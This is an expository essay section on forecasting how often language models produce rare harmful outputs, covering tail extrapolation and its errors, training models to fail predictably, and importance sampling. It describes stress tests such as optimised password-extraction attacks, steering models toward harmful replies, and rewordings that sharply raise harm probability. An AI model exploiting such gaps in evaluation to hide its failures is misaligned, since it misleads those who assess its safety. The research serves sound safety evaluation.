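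Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on 85,601 user messages to ChatGPT that a public collection marks as toxic. They counted a reply as bad if it began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the next 2,050. This was the ninth-largest under-prediction among 40 sets of prompts.

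Forty-four prompts make a harsh test, because the ten highest scores are nearly a quarter of the sample and hardly count as extremes. Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar offensive-word score with larger tests, and deployments ten times as large. Their average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. With 5,000 prompts, it was also too high for three of the four other natural scores they examined, including the length of the reply. So the method doesn't always under-predict, but a user can't easily tell in advance whether a forecast will be too high or too low.

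### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error in the highest score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

The *rank term* $T$ reflects chance in which prompts end up in the test and deployment sets. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model. It usually raises the forecast, because the standard rule for assigning shares to the highest scores tends to overstate how common they are. In the worked example, this bias would typically make the forecast for 10,000 prompts about 2.5 times too high. A different rule can remove the bias but not the random scatter.

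The *curvature term* $C$ comes from a bend in the line and can have either sign. The *occupancy term* $G$ appears when the test set misses a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that occurs in deployment, and it always lowers the forecast.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes the tendency to over-predict as the safer direction of error. That is true of each over-prediction, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the amount of over-prediction varies with the shape of the tail, so it isn't a dependable safety margin. Missing a single kind of prompt can also outweigh the over-prediction.

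They prove a more discouraging result about test sets that differ slightly from deployment. Two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of the distance between distributions, yet their highest values can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment with real prompts. That would reduce the mismatch, but some users will already have encountered the model's failures by then.

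### Training a model to fail predictably

The bend in the line and the gap left by missing prompts both depend on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part that stands in for the test and a large part for deployment, use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

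Training can make a model's failures easier to predict by making them more likely. In an early version of the training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore blocks adjustments aimed at raising an input's risk score.

In one of the two main experiments, a small language model holds a secret password and users try to extract it. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model to keep the password secret. In the other experiment, an agent crosses a grid that occasionally contains many traps. The new training cut the squared error by a factor of 14,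 about the same as ordinary training to do the task better. After a further statistical correction to both, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training. Because these errors are squared, the factors of 60 and 14 correspond to reductions in the typical error by factors of about 8 and 4.

Both experiments used tests designed to usually miss the dangerous inputs, but the training data contained many of them. The results therefore show that a model can learn to be predictable on kinds of danger its developers already have examples of. When the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from harsher ones, the squared error before training rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training still cut this error by a factor of about 59, but the training data again included examples of the harsher attacks.

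On the toxic messages, the first attempts at training ruined the models, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. Gentler training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the trained models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. In the illustrated case, the error fell from 1.8 orders of magnitude to less than 0.3.

### Making failures common and reweighting them

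*Importance sampling*, which Uesato and colleagues used to estimate crash rates, avoids extrapolation by testing likely failures more often and then reweighting the results, as in audits with unequal rates. If $P(x)$ is the natural chance of an input $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its chance in the test, each failure counts as

$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a tester makes failure-causing inputs 100,000 times as common as they are in real use, and 100 of 1,000 test inputs fail. Each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1{,}000$, or one in a million. Estimating that rate by random sampling would take many millions of tests.

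*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways of estimating these probabilities on very small models. Wu and Hilton chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling, limited to about 65,000 runs, gave better estimates than random sampling or extrapolation from the models' internal activity.

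Importance sampling works only if a search can find failures to reweight. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled string that nobody can work backwards from. No feasible search could find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the chance of that output as zero, even though the true chance is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. The method also requires an exact formula for each input's probability. Wu and Hilton had one because their inputs were strings of independently chosen word fragments, but nobody has one for the messages that real users send.

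Angell and colleagues avoid that requirement by fixing the prompt and sampling the replies. They alter a model's internal activity to make it more likely to give harmful answers, collect its replies, and weight each by how likely the original model was to write it. Their method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* reports a newer method that does significantly better.

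Their results also show that the estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of prompts. For the model Phi-4, one request had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of a harmful answer, and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Looking at many rewordings together was more informative. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests as a test, they accurately predicted how dangerous the worst of the remaining 70% would be. They counted how many test requests exceeded each level of risk, without fitting a line, so the forecast could never exceed the highest risk in the test. That is reasonable for a deployment about twice the size of the test, but not for one a thousand times the size.

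Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) combine reweighting with a measure of closeness in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They studied how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story off partway, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep endings that make the text harder to read. Repeating this many times produces stories the model would almost never write unprompted, and reweighting gives an estimate of how rare they are.

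| Method | What the tester needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a line (Jones and colleagues) | A graded score for each input, and test inputs like those in real use | The line bends, or the test lacks a dangerous kind of input |
| Reweighting inputs (Wu and Hilton) | A formula for the chance of each input, and a search that finds failures | The search finds none |
| Reweighting replies (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights, and a judge that recognises harm | The judge overlooks the harm, or real prompts differ from the test |

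Importance sampling also has to cause the failures it measures. This is harmless when the failure is an offensive word, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Extending a line requires only near-failures, so it is the better choice for an agent whose worst actions should not happen even once.

### From the chance of a bad output to its cost

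A forecast of how often an output will occur does not measure how much harm the output will do, and neither does the rule of three. The forecast therefore makes a heavy tail in the harm from failures no easier to estimate.

The grid experiment is a partial exception. Its risk score was expected regret, the average amount by which the agent's result falls short of the best possible one. The line therefore forecast a loss directly, which was possible because the rules of the game define the loss for every outcome. A company could score a refund agent the same way in a simulator, but the simulator would include only the consequences its designers had thought of.

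Latent defects are even harder to forecast, because many of them produce no near-failures. Before CrowdStrike's July update, for example, the measured chance of a crash was zero. A probability of zero has no finite score, so there would have been no points to fit a line to.

How close a video comes to triggering the FFmpeg flaw can be measured by the number of slices in a frame, but someone would have to know about the flaw to think of counting them. Extrapolating from the highest counts in ordinary videos would probably suggest that no realistic number of videos would include one with enough slices to trigger the flaw. That forecast could be accurate for ordinary videos and still be useless against an attacker, who can deliberately make a video with that many slices.
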